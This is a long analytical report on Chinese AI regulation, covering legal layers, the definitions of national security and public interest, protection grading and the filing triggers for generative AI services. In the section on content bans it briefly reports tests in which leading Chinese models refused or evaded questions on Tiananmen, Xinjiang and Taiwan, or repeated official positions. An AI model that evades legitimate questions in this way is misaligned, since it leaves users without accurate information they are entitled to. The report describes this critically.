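# National security and public interest in China's AI rules, and the problem of unpublished risk criteria

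## How China makes rules for AI

China has no single law on artificial intelligence (AI). It governs AI through general laws on networks and data, a growing set of rules for particular kinds of service, and technical standards that fill in the detail. Some of the heaviest duties in these texts apply only to systems that may affect "national security" or the "public interest". Whether a system faces those duties therefore depends on who judges its possible effects and what test they use.

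Before a firm opens a chatbot to the public in China, it must work out which category the service belongs to, because the category determines its duties. If the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", the firm must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online services and AI. The firm has further duties if it holds "important data" or if the chatbot runs inside a power company's critical systems. If the firm keeps the model in-house, the rules on generative AI do not apply.

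A wrong guess about unpublished risk criteria can be expensive. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a summary of the newly amended Cybersecurity Law, gives a maximum fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical information infrastructure whose security failures have especially grave consequences. The maximum for other network operators is 2 million yuan. Enforcement has also picked up. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a nationwide CAC campaign in April 2026 whose targets included providers that had skipped mandatory filing.

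### From statutes to guides

The tests that sort services into categories sit in texts of very different legal weight.

| Layer | Who issues it | Main texts for AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law (2016, amended 2025); Data Security Law (2021); Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Binding; prevail over every layer below |
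| Administrative regulations | State Council, the central government | Regulation on Network Data Security Management | Binding |
| Departmental rules | CAC, often jointly with ministries | Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), deep synthesis (2023), generative AI (2023), labelling (2025), human-like companions (2026) | Binding, within the limits of laws and regulations |
| National standards | Standardization Administration | GB 45438-2025 on labelling; GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI security | GB mandatory; GB/T recommended |
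| Guides and frameworks | TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity and AI security standards | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025); guidelines on AI agents (2026) | Not binding |

The three laws apply to an AI system because it runs on a network, processes data or handles personal information, though none of them is specifically about AI. The State Council has so far made few rules on AI. According to HSF Kramer's summary, its data regulation requires providers of generative AI to strengthen the security management of their training data and guard against data security risks.

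Most duties specific to AI come from the departmental rules, which the CAC has issued one technology at a time. The recommendation rules, in force since March 2022, cover the algorithms that rank and push content to users. The deep synthesis rules of January 2023 cover synthetic text, voices, faces and scenes, including deepfakes. The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023 and cover services that generate content for "the public within the PRC", a phrase with a very wide interpretation according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. All three use the same public-opinion criterion to trigger filing and security assessment. Chinese lawyers call this method "small-incision" legislation, meaning that each narrow rule addresses a specific problem and supplements the general laws. The method lets the CAC move quickly, but it also means that one product can fall under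 several rules at once. For example, a chatbot that speaks in a cloned voice and recommends videos falls under all three.

Under China's Legislation Law, a departmental rule may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or a State Council text. A firm that doubts a CAC requirement can therefore ask, at least in principle, which law or State Council text it is based on.

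The line between binding and optional text is less clear in the standards that sit below the rules. GB standards are binding because the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators and providers of network products to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards. GB/T standards are only recommendations, but Legal 500 reports that regulators refer to them widely when judging compliance, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* calls them significant references for companies. The clearest example is GB/T 45654-2025, which sets out security requirements for training data, models and operations. It also contains guidance on filing with the authorities, so firms use a formally voluntary document to prepare a compulsory filing. The same requirements first appeared in TC260-003, a TC260 technical document, which ranks below a national standard.

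TC260's frameworks can also lead to binding standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the AI Safety Governance Framework with the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. The record so far gives this some support. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and a draft map of the necessary standards four months later. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI content, were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks, and a draft followed in 2026.

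### Who regulates what

Several agencies share responsibility for AI. Under Article 9 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (CSET's English text, 2026), the cyberspace departments handle overall coordination, while telecommunications, public security and other authorities are in charge of their own fields.

In practice, the CAC has led the drafting of most AI-specific rules, runs filing and security assessment, and coordinates enforcement. It shares its staff and leadership with a Communist Party body, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists among the principal drafters of the Cybersecurity Law. TC260 formally belongs to the standardization system, but Sheehan and Singer also place it under the CAC. So a single organisation helps to draft the statute, writes the rules,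 guides the committee that fills in their details, and decides on individual filings. This may make decisions more consistent, but an independent check on a classification would have to come from outside that organisation.

The other agencies come in by subject:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry, takes part in standard-setting and issued the 2026 measures on ethics review together with other departments.
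- The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, pursues AI-enabled fraud, deepfake offences and other cybercrime.
- State security agencies, under the Ministry of State Security, have a claim on companies' help: Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to give them and the police technical support in protecting national security and investigating crimes.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation handles unfair competition and consumer protection, including algorithmic discrimination.
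- Sector regulators keep their own ground, such as the National Medical Products Administration in healthcare and the National Financial Regulatory Administration in finance.

A bank that offers customers an AI adviser may therefore have to satisfy the CAC about the public-facing service and the financial regulator about the advice.

### Is a comprehensive AI law coming?

A single AI law could in theory gather the scattered tests in one place, but accounts of its progress conflict. Legal 500 writes that the legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for both 2025 and 2026. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) found that the law had not moved up in priority in the State Council's 2025 agenda.

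The NPC Standing Committee's annual legislative plans sort projects into bills already under review, bills due for a first reading, and a preparatory tier with no commitment to a date. *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) schedules 37 bills in the first two groups and *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) schedules 34, none of them an AI law. Legal 500 is right that AI is on the plans, but in both years it appears only in the preparatory tier, without a named statute. The plans list a telecommunications law or a consumption tax law by title, while AI comes at the end of the paragraph, in a phrase about projects on subjects such as the tax system and the "healthy development of artificial intelligence". The departments concerned are to continue research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will take up the result "as circumstances warrant" (视情).

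The State Council's plans have, if anything, become less specific about an AI law. According to CMS, the 2023 plan included preparations to submit a draft Artificial Intelligence Law to the legislature. The annex to the 2025 plan, *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), has no such draft among its 16 bills or in its reserve list. The 2026 plan, translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), doesn't include one either, although its preface contains a promise to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. The 2026 plan does schedule a revision of the State Council's measures on internet information services, with the CAC as one of the drafters. That revision could change the legal basis for the departmental rules sooner than an AI law would.

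On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, repeated officials' earlier promise, saying that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, alongside separate laws and rules on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, noted that the country still had no dedicated national AI statute. No official draft is public, and for now a firm has to find its category in the existing layers of rules.

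### What the Cybersecurity Law now says about AI

The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which had not changed since it took effect in 2017. The amendment bill had its first reading in September 2025, and the AI article was added for the second reading in October. The Standing Committee passed the bill on October 28, and it came into force on January 1, 2026.

Under the new Article 20, the state is to support basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring and supervision, and promote AI's use and healthy development. It is also to support the use of AI in cybersecurity. The article places no duty on any company and contains no test for sorting systems into categories. Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature, had described it in advance as a provision of principle,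 according to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025).

Legal 500 sees the AI article in China's amended Cybersecurity Law as a statutory basis for later AI rules. This is useful to regulators because departmental rules are limited in what they can impose. But a sentence requiring the state to strengthen supervision may not be enough to support a specific duty on a specific firm. The legislature's decision to put the article in this law is also significant. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the law as "a fundamental national security law", and the law's first article lists national security and the public interest among its purposes.

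### One word for safety and security

Article 20 also illustrates a common problem in English accounts of Chinese AI rules, which is that the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and faulty products, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. Chinese legal texts can use *anquan* without specifying which sense applies.

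The article in the final law calls for stronger 安全监管, as quoted by 金 (2026) in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*. CSET translates this as "security supervision", and DLA Piper as "safety oversight". Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) uses both words in one sentence, writing "security risk monitoring" and "AI safety regulations" where the Chinese summary of the draft has 安全 each time. HSF Kramer's overview calls TC260's framework a "Safety" document in some places and a "Security" document in others.

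A 安全评估, usually translated as "security assessment", can cover leaked personal data, dangerous instructions and politically forbidden content. Sheehan and Singer judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy and discrimination as secondary concerns. Translating 安全 only as "safety" may obscure this political purpose, while translating it only as "security" may obscure the ordinary product risks that the assessment also covers.

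### Three questions to ask of any criterion

The firm with the chatbot can plan better if the criteria that decide its category are published and definite, and if decisions under them come with reasons.

A firm can tell in advance which duties will apply to it only if the criteria are both published and definite. A published criterion is one that the firm can read before it acts, unlike an instruction that circulates only among officials. Publication helps the firm little if the wording is so broad that two careful lawyers would put the same service in different categories. A numerical threshold or a closed list is more definite than a phrase such as "may affect the public interest".

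If a regulator accepts or refuses a filing without explaining why, outsiders can see the result but cannot check it against the criterion. The CAC, for example, publishes and updates a list of generative AI services that have completed its procedures, but a listing does not show how the regulator classified the service or on what facts. A classification is auditable if someone other than the deciding regulator can check it, which requires a known criterion and some record of how the regulator applied it.

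Some Chinese legislators, as well as foreigners and companies, want clearer criteria. In 2025 the Yunnan delegation to the NPC proposed a law that would set general standards for classifying and grading cross-border data flows and let individual industries add their own. According to *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2026), the National Data Administration and other departments in effect turned the proposal down because they preferred to carry out existing policies, and the NPC committee that reviewed it agreed.

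## What national security and public interest mean in Chinese law

Article 2 of the National Security Law, which the NPC Standing Committee passed on July 1, 2015, gives a general legal definition of "national security". "Public interest" appears in the Constitution, the Civil Code and the main AI rules, but no statute defines it for general use.

### The definition in Article 2

Article 2 describes a condition and a capability. In the Hong Kong government's English version, the condition is one in which certain interests are "relatively free from danger and internal or external threats". The capability is the state's power to keep things that way. The protected interests fall into four groups:

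- political power (政权), sovereignty, national unity and territorial integrity;
- the people's welfare;
- sustainable economic and social development;
- "other major interests of the state".

The word 政权 refers to the system of rule as well as the country. DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), renders it as "national regime", and Article 15 of the law lists the leadership of the Communist Party first among the state's security tasks. So a challenge to the Party's rule counts as a national security matter even if it involves no foreign power or violence.

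The legislature left the list open on purpose. Presenting the draft, Li Shishi, then head of the NPC Standing Committee's legal office, told legislators that national security covers the state's core interests and any other major interests weighty enough to affect national security (NPC Standing Committee official gazette, 2015). This test is circular, because a firm would already need to know what affects national security to apply it.

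Later drafts added more open clauses. Some legislators asked for a catch-all provision in the chapter on security tasks, which led to Article 34. It lets the state keep revising those tasks as its development needs change. Others complained that the article on security reviews, now Article 59, was too general. The drafting committee added a list that includes foreign investment, key technologies, and network products and services. It ended the list with "other major affairs and activities", which it said would provide a legal basis for reviewing matters it had not named.

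Legislators also found the provisions on liability too vague to apply, and some wanted a separate chapter on it. The committee kept the provisions general and left the details to other laws, such as the Criminal Law and the Counter-Espionage Law. The National Security Law therefore defines national security but sets no thresholds or fines.

Critics immediately attacked the definition. An essay translated in Human Rights in China's *China's National Security Law* (2015) called national security a "highly subjective, vague, and elusive concept" that legislation was very unlikely to define. I-CONnect's *The Metastasis of "National Security" in China* was blunter, using the heading "Defining Everything As 'National Security'". The essay's complaint would apply to many countries' statutes, but the gazette shows that in China legislators pointed out the vagueness during drafting, and the committee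 narrowed some of it and deliberately kept the rest.

### The "holistic" concept

Article 3 bases all national security work on what official translations call the "holistic" approach to national security (总体国家安全观), also translated as "comprehensive" or "overall". Xi Jinping first put the concept forward in 2014, according to the introduction to Chen's *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*.

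The concept gives each kind of security a role. The people's security is the purpose, political security the foundation and economic security the basis. Military, cultural and social security serve as guarantees, and international security as a support. The law's second chapter then goes through the fields one by one, and several bear directly on AI:

- **Political and ideological security.** Article 15 covers subversion and separatism. Article 23 calls on the state to resist harmful culture and keep the initiative in ideology.
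- **Economic security.** Articles 19 and 20 cover key industries, major infrastructure and financial risk.
- **Technological security.** Article 24 calls for home-grown, controllable technology in important fields.
- **Network and data security.** Article 25 covers attacks, theft of secrets, the spread of unlawful or harmful information, and the security of data in important areas.

Official lists of fields have grown since 2014, from 11 to more than 20, and AI and data now have places of their own.

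Under the holistic concept of national security, almost any popular AI product touches at least one field. Most of these products would fall outside a definition limited to defence and espionage. Touching a field doesn't alone create a duty for the company, since most articles in the second chapter begin with "The State" and set tasks for the government. Article 11 gives companies a general responsibility to safeguard national security, but specific duties, such as assessments or filings, come from other laws and rules.

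### Chen Yixin's six risks

In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, applied the concept to AI in an article for the CAC magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported the article in English, and JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) described its six risks in more detail. All six fall within fields that the 2015 law already covers.

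| Risk | Chen's examples | Closest articles of the National Security Law |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours, automated accounts that stir up conflict | 15, 23 |
| Cyberattack and defence | Models that find software flaws and link them into attacks | 25 |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies' data mining; users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products | 15, 25 |
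| Unequal technological development | Foreign entity lists, technology controls, closed ecosystems | 24 |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, bias, misuse of personal information, unclear liability | 29 |
| Warfare | Target recognition, combined intelligence, support for command decisions | 18 |

Some of these would be security matters in any country. Chen cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI is making it faster to find vulnerabilities and build malicious software, which puts critical infrastructure at risk. The social governance entry is more unusual because it covers biased algorithms, misused personal data and uncertainty about who is liable for an automated decision, which a consumer agency or a civil court might handle elsewhere. Chen lists these problems alongside battlefield targeting without indicating how serious a case has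 to be before it concerns national security.

The political risk depends partly on scale. Chen says more than 500 million people were using Chinese AI products in June 2026, and JRJ reports a daily volume of over 140 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models process. The minister says hostile groups can use generative AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Ordinary users are served by the same tools, so a provider can't avoid this risk just by staying out of politics.

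The article is a minister's statement of policy. It does not bind companies and contains no classification criterion, but it is useful evidence of how officials read the statutory term, especially because Chen also called for stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring AI risks, and faster legislation on AI development and use. The article also supports AI development. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), David Cowhig's translation of the article's opening, describes innovation as the main driving force, security as the baseline, and AI as a strategic industry that the state must develop.

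Chinese leaders object when other governments define national security too broadly. In a white paper on national security, the Chinese government (2025) opposed "overstretching the concept". Xi made the same point about AI at a conference in July 2026, according to Xinhua. Chen's article lists foreign technology controls, imposed in the name of national security, among its six risks. These statements are aimed at foreign restrictions on China and don't include a test for when a security claim goes too far, so a Chinese firm could hardly use them to contest a broad reading of national security at home.

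### Public interest: lists for particular purposes

Chinese legislators considered defining the public interest when they drafted the Property Law of 2007, but decided against it. Some wanted a definition because the state may take private property only when the public interest requires it. The legislature's law committee replied that the public interest differs from field to field and that separate laws should deal with it. The Civil Code, which replaced the Property Law in 2021, kept this rule on taking property and does not define the public interest either.

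In one field, the State Council did write a list. Its 2011 Regulation on the Expropriation of Buildings on State-Owned Land and Compensation lets a city or county government take a building only for one of these needs:

1. national defence and foreign affairs;
2. government-organised infrastructure, such as energy, transport and water projects;
3. government-organised public services, such as education, health, environmental protection and disaster prevention;
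4. government-organised affordable housing;
5. government-organised redevelopment of run-down districts under the planning law;
6. other public interest needs laid down in laws or administrative regulations.

A homeowner can compare a demolition order with this list. Some cases still require judgement, particularly redevelopment, where a city might include shops and offices in a project to renew an old district. But the catch-all at the end is much tighter than the one in Article 59 of the National Security Law. Only the legislature or the State Council can add to the expropriation list, so a ministry can't extend it through its own rules or a decision in a single case. The Land Administration Law has had a similar list for taking rural land since 2020.

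The CAC couldn't copy the State Council's list into an AI rule, because the list sets out purposes for which the government may act, while AI rules need to identify harms that a company might cause. But the list shows that Chinese lawmakers can replace "public interest" with criteria a citizen can check, at least in a narrow enough field.

### Social order and individual rights

AI rules usually name the public interest alongside several related interests. Article 6 of the deep synthesis rules forbids using the technology to endanger national security, damage the country's image, harm the public interest, disrupt economic or social order, or infringe other people's lawful rights. A scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), similarly names national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights of individuals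 and organisations separately in Articles 1, 2 and 8. The draft has no legal force.

Chinese law doesn't consistently separate national security from the public interest. The expropriation regulation treats national security as one example of the public interest, while the AI rules list the two side by side.

The clearest published account of the differences is in a technical standard, GB/T 22240-2020, which guides the grading of networks and information systems. It gives examples of harm to each interest:

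- **National security:** threats to the stability of political power, territorial sovereignty, national unity or the socialist market economy.
- **Social order:** disruption to the work of government bodies, companies, schools or hospitals, to public places and transport, or to people's daily lives.
- **Public interest:** obstacles to people's use of public facilities, open data or public services.
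- **Lawful rights:** damage to the legally protected rights and interests of particular citizens, companies or other organisations.

Under these examples, a chatbot that reveals one patient's diagnosis harms that patient's lawful rights. A chatbot failure that keeps residents from reaching a public health service harms the public interest. A false evacuation notice that empties a railway station disrupts social order. One incident can cause all three kinds of harm. The standard's idea of the public interest is fairly narrow, covering mainly access to shared services. Each of the first three lists ends with a catch-all item for other matters.

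The distinction also affects who can act. A person whose rights an AI service has infringed can sue. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou, 2026) describes guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026. Under this guidance, creating and publishing someone's recognisable digital likeness without consent infringes that person's rights. The court generally applies fault-based liability, considering factors such as how autonomous and transparent the system is. When the public interest is harmed, the Civil Procedure Law lets prosecutors and legally designated bodies sue. The police handle disturbances of public order, such as deliberately spreading rumours.

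### Four jobs in the AI rules

The two terms do different work in different articles. The table gives one example of each.

| Job | Article | Wording | Effect on a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a law's purpose | Generative AI measures, Art. 1 | "safeguard national security and the public interest" | No duty of its own; guides how officials read the other articles |
| Banning content | Generative AI measures, Art. 4 | no content "endangering national security and interests" | The firm must prevent such output |
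| Triggering review | Deep synthesis rules, Art. 15 | scenes that "may involve national security", the national image or the public interest | The firm must carry out a security assessment or commission one |
| Grounding penalties | Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 42 | data handling that "endangers national security or the public interest" | The CAC may cut a foreign organisation off from personal information from China |

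Vague wording does little harm in a statement of purpose, because a company can't breach a statement of purpose. It matters more in a content ban, though much of the harm falls on users, because a provider can protect itself by blocking more than the law requires. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan, or repeated official positions. Providers also have numerical content tests, which let them measure their compliance with much of the ban before launch.

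A review trigger is harder to manage because it decides whether a duty exists. Article 15 of the deep synthesis rules requires a security assessment for tools that generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information. An engineer can tell whether a tool is covered by looking at what it does. The same article also requires an assessment for tools that generate or edit "special objects or scenes" that may involve national security, the national image, national interests or the public interest. A general image model can draw a naval base, so on a literal reading every such model needs an assessment. On a narrower reading, the clause covers only tools built for sensitive subjects, and the rules don't specify which reading is right. A cautious firm can carry out the assessment anyway, but it may be paying for one that the rules don't require.

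When a case involves penalties, a firm learns what "national security" and "public interest" mean only after it has acted. Article 5 of the Administrative Penalty Law bars authorities from basing a penalty on an unpublished provision, but this gives firms little protection when a published provision is too broad to apply with confidence. Article 42 of the Personal Information Protection Law, for instance, has no scale of harm and no list of examples.

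However, the two terms support fewer fines than their prominence might suggest. Article 21 of the generative AI measures refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes. The largest fines in the amended Cybersecurity Law depend on harm to cybersecurity, such as the loss of a critical system's main functions. According to the Library of Congress summary, the 10 million yuan maximum applies only to operators of critical infrastructure. But Zou writes that it applies to any network operator whose failures have especially grave consequences, and that individuals directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan.

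### A published scale: the multi-level protection scheme

China's multi-level protection scheme (等级保护) has long turned these broad terms into grades. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to protect their systems under the scheme, which the police supervise. The scheme sorts systems into five levels, with stricter security requirements at each higher level. The central table in its grading guide, GB/T 22240-2020, in force since November 2020, grades a system by whose interests would suffer if it were damaged and how badly.

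| Interest harmed | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful rights of citizens, companies and other organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Social order and the public interest share a row, so a grader doesn't have to choose between them. Harm to private rights, however severe, cannot take a system above level 2. Any harm to national security puts the system at level 3 or higher. In the lower two rows, a one-step mistake in either direction changes the result by exactly one level.

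The standard also describes the three degrees of harm. Harm is ordinary if an organisation works less well but can still perform its main functions. It is serious if the organisation's capacity drops markedly and its main functions are badly affected, and especially serious if it can no longer perform them. Legal trouble, financial loss and wider social effects count too. The grader measures harm to private rights against the interests of the person or organisation affected, and harm to the other interests against those of the whole industry or country.

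Suppose a health authority runs a chatbot that books appointments at every public hospital in a city of three million people. The grading would go as follows:

1. **Define the system.** The grader includes the chatbot, the booking database and the servers that support them, and identifies the health authority as the body responsible for their security.
2. **Grade the information.** A leak would expose patients' medical details. If the grader finds serious harm to their lawful rights, the result is level 2, and it would still be level 2 if the harm were especially serious.
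3. **Grade the service.** A breakdown would obstruct access to a public service, which harms the public interest. If patients can still book by telephone or at a counter, the harm is probably ordinary, which gives level 2. If the hospitals have closed those channels, the grader could reasonably call the harm serious, which gives level 3.
4. **Take the higher result.** The system ends up at level 2 in a city with working alternatives, and at level 3 in a city without them.

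The grader uses judgement to choose the row and column, and the table then gives the level. A breakdown that paralyses one city's hospitals may look serious for the city but minor for the national health system, and the standard sets no threshold for patients affected or hours lost. Choosing the row can be just as difficult. If the grader thinks that the medical records of three million people bear on national security, even ordinary harm puts the system at level 3.

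Under the scheme's 2007 administrative measures, a level 3 system needs a security assessment at least once a year. The operator proposes the grade. For level 2 and above, it must also obtain an expert review, get approval from its sector's authority if there is one, and file with the police. The police have ten working days to issue a certificate or tell the operator to reconsider an inaccurate grade. Operators can see the scale in advance, and officials who disagree with a grade can identify the row or column in dispute.

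The scheme measures what would happen if someone stole or altered a system's data or put the system out of service. This leaves a large gap for AI, because a chatbot that writes convincing political rumours may be working as its engineers intended, and its protection level is a poor guide to that danger. TC260's draft standard on AI risk, which has five levels of its own, is an attempt to grade the applications themselves.

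## Which AI services must file: public opinion and social mobilization

The CAC relies on the public-opinion criterion, which triggers security assessment and filing, to address the rumours that protection levels do not cover. Regulators wrote its wording, "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力), for news sites and social media before generative AI existed.

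### From news sites to chatbots

The CAC used an early version of this criterion in its October 2017 rules on online news, which DigiChina translated as *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017). In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, Xie and Zhao (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, trace the AI criterion to Article 7 of those rules. Article 7 required news providers to assess any new function with "news public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability".

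A year later the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security dropped the word "news" and extended the duty to internet information services in general. The 2018 provisions, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), made providers inspect themselves but put no new limits on what people could post. The China Media Project described the targets as services that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action. Providers must assess, among other things, "the risk of losing control over social mobilization".

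The CAC then carried the phrase into its three main AI rules:

- **Recommendation algorithms (2022).** Article 24 requires providers that meet the criterion to file "within 10 working days of providing services", in the wording of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 27 adds a security assessment.
- **Deep synthesis (2023).** Article 19 repeats the filing duty and extends it to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology to other providers.
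- **Generative AI (2023).** Article 17 imposes both duties on "generative AI services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) translates it.

### Is the criterion undefined?

Commentators often say that nobody has defined the criterion. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, write that the regulations contain no explicit definition, and this is true of the three AI rules. But Article 2 of the 2018 provisions does explain the phrase. It covers two groups of services:

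1. forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, livestreams, information sharing, mini-apps "and other such information services", along with similar functions inside a larger product;
2. other services that give the public a channel for expressing opinions, or that have the capacity to "incite the public to engage in specific activities".

The Chinese verb translated as "incite" is 发动, which is closer to "mobilise". An app that gets people to donate blood could therefore meet the second test as easily as one that gets them to protest.

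Formally, Article 2 explains the phrase only for the 2018 provisions. The generative AI measures refer to "relevant state provisions" on security assessment without naming the 2018 provisions. Xie and Zhao therefore treated Article 2 as a guide to the AI rules, and warned that the loose reference might bring in other requirements.

The CAC has since applied the 2018 provisions directly to AI services. *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a CAC bulletin carried by Xinhua, describes ten enforcement cases, including two in which companies were penalized partly or wholly for lacking a security assessment. A Sichuan company ran a mini-app inside WeChat that offered AI chat and image generation without the required labels, and regulators ordered it offline. A Jiangsu company ran two "API relay" websites, which passed users' questions to several companies' models through their programming interfaces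 (APIs). It received a warning and an order to correct the problem. The CAC cited the 2018 provisions in both cases, so it is too strong to call the filing criterion "undefined".

But the definition fits AI badly. Most of the services it lists let people publish to, or talk with, other people, while a chatbot usually answers one user at a time. The Sichuan product matched the list because it was a mini-app, but that format doesn't indicate whether a product influences opinion. The Jiangsu websites are harder to place because they could fall under "information sharing" or the open-ended second group, and the CAC did not explain the choice in its summary.

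The mobilization half of Article 2 could reasonably be read to include chatbots. A system that gives millions of people the same slanted answer may shape opinion more than a small forum does, and a persuasive one could urge its users to act. But the same reading could include almost any product that produces fluent text, and the article doesn't specify how much capacity to mobilize people a service needs before it must file.

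### What a provider has to do

Meeting the criterion can lead to four procedures. The CAC's rules describe the first two. The most useful accounts of the other two are the Guangzhou government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, and the CAC's notices.

| Procedure | Who does it | Where and when | Published basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Providers that meet the criterion | Report to the local cyberspace office and police before launch | 2018 provisions, Arts. 3 and 7 |
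| Algorithm filing | The same providers, plus technical supporters | CAC's online system, within 10 working days of starting the service | Recommendation rules, Arts. 24–25; deep synthesis rules, Art. 19 |
| Large-model filing | Providers of generative AI open to the public, unless registration is enough | Provincial cyberspace office, then the national CAC, before launch | Generative AI measures, Art. 17, which mentions only algorithm filing |
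| Registration | Services that directly call a model already on file | Local cyberspace office | CAC notices; no article in the measures |

Under the 2018 provisions, a provider assesses itself or hires someone else to do it. It must reassess if new technology or a marked rise in users greatly changes the service's influence, or if harmful information spreads despite its safeguards. A city-level cyberspace office or police force can also require an assessment by written notice. Officials then review the report, and may order a new one or inspect the company. If they see relatively major risks that "may influence national security, social order, or the public interest", provincial or higher authorities bring in experts. The provisions don't require a company to wait for a favourable decision before it launches.

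According to Xie and Zhao, the police handle most of this work in practice, and the industry ministry has a separate assessment system for telecommunications businesses. A provider can therefore complete a "security assessment" for one authority and still have to complete another for a different one.

**Algorithm filing** also looks like a light requirement in the written rules. Article 25 of the recommendation rules requires the authorities to grant a filing within 30 working days if the materials are complete, and to refuse it with an explanation if they are not. It gives no other ground for refusal. The company may already be operating when it files, because Article 24 counts the filing deadline from the start of the service. Xie and Zhao found that filing usually took two to three months in 2023 because of requests for extra documents. A company that fails to file normally receives a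 warning and an order to correct the failure. Under Article 31, it is fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refuses to comply or the case is serious.

**Large-model filing** is much more demanding. The Guangzhou guide describes it as follows:

1. The company reports to the provincial cyberspace office and obtains the filing form.
2. It assesses its own model, prepares documents such as its data-labelling rules and list of blocked keywords, and sets up test accounts.
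3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises its documents or changes the model in line with the office's feedback, then applies again.
4. The national CAC conducts a second document and technical review. It issues a filing number or sends the company back to the beginning.

This goes well beyond the completeness check in Article 25. A company with complete paperwork may still have to change its model before the public can use it. Pi and colleagues call this a "de facto dual registration system", with one track for algorithms and another for models. They also find no explicit legal basis for the repeated consultations and tests with local CAC offices. Article 17 requires a security assessment as well as filing, and the CAC could argue that testing the model is part of that assessment. That would explain the tests, but it wouldn't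 give companies a binding text that sets out the steps.

**Registration** also developed outside the text of the measures. It covers applications that directly call a filed model's capabilities through an API or by other means, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* recorded 105 registrations by the end of 2024. By October 31, 2026, the CAC's total was 955, compared with 1,245 filed services. Applications already online must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

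Companies can easily underestimate what this route requires. According to the Guangzhou guide, applicants for registration don't have to submit a security assessment report. But the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau warned in December 2026 that companies using a filed base model are not automatically exempt. Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports the bureau's view that anyone who offers an application to the public must complete both registration and their own security assessment. The two positions are compatible if the assessment report goes to a different office, as the 2018 provisions allow. A start-up that follows only the registration checklist could still end up like the Jiangsu company.

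### Who is outside the rules?

Article 17 of the generative AI measures applies only to services that are offered to the public in mainland China and meet the public-opinion criterion. The first condition excludes many cases, because Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The CAC's draft of April 2023 had no such limit. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, attribute the narrower final scope to comments during the public consultation.

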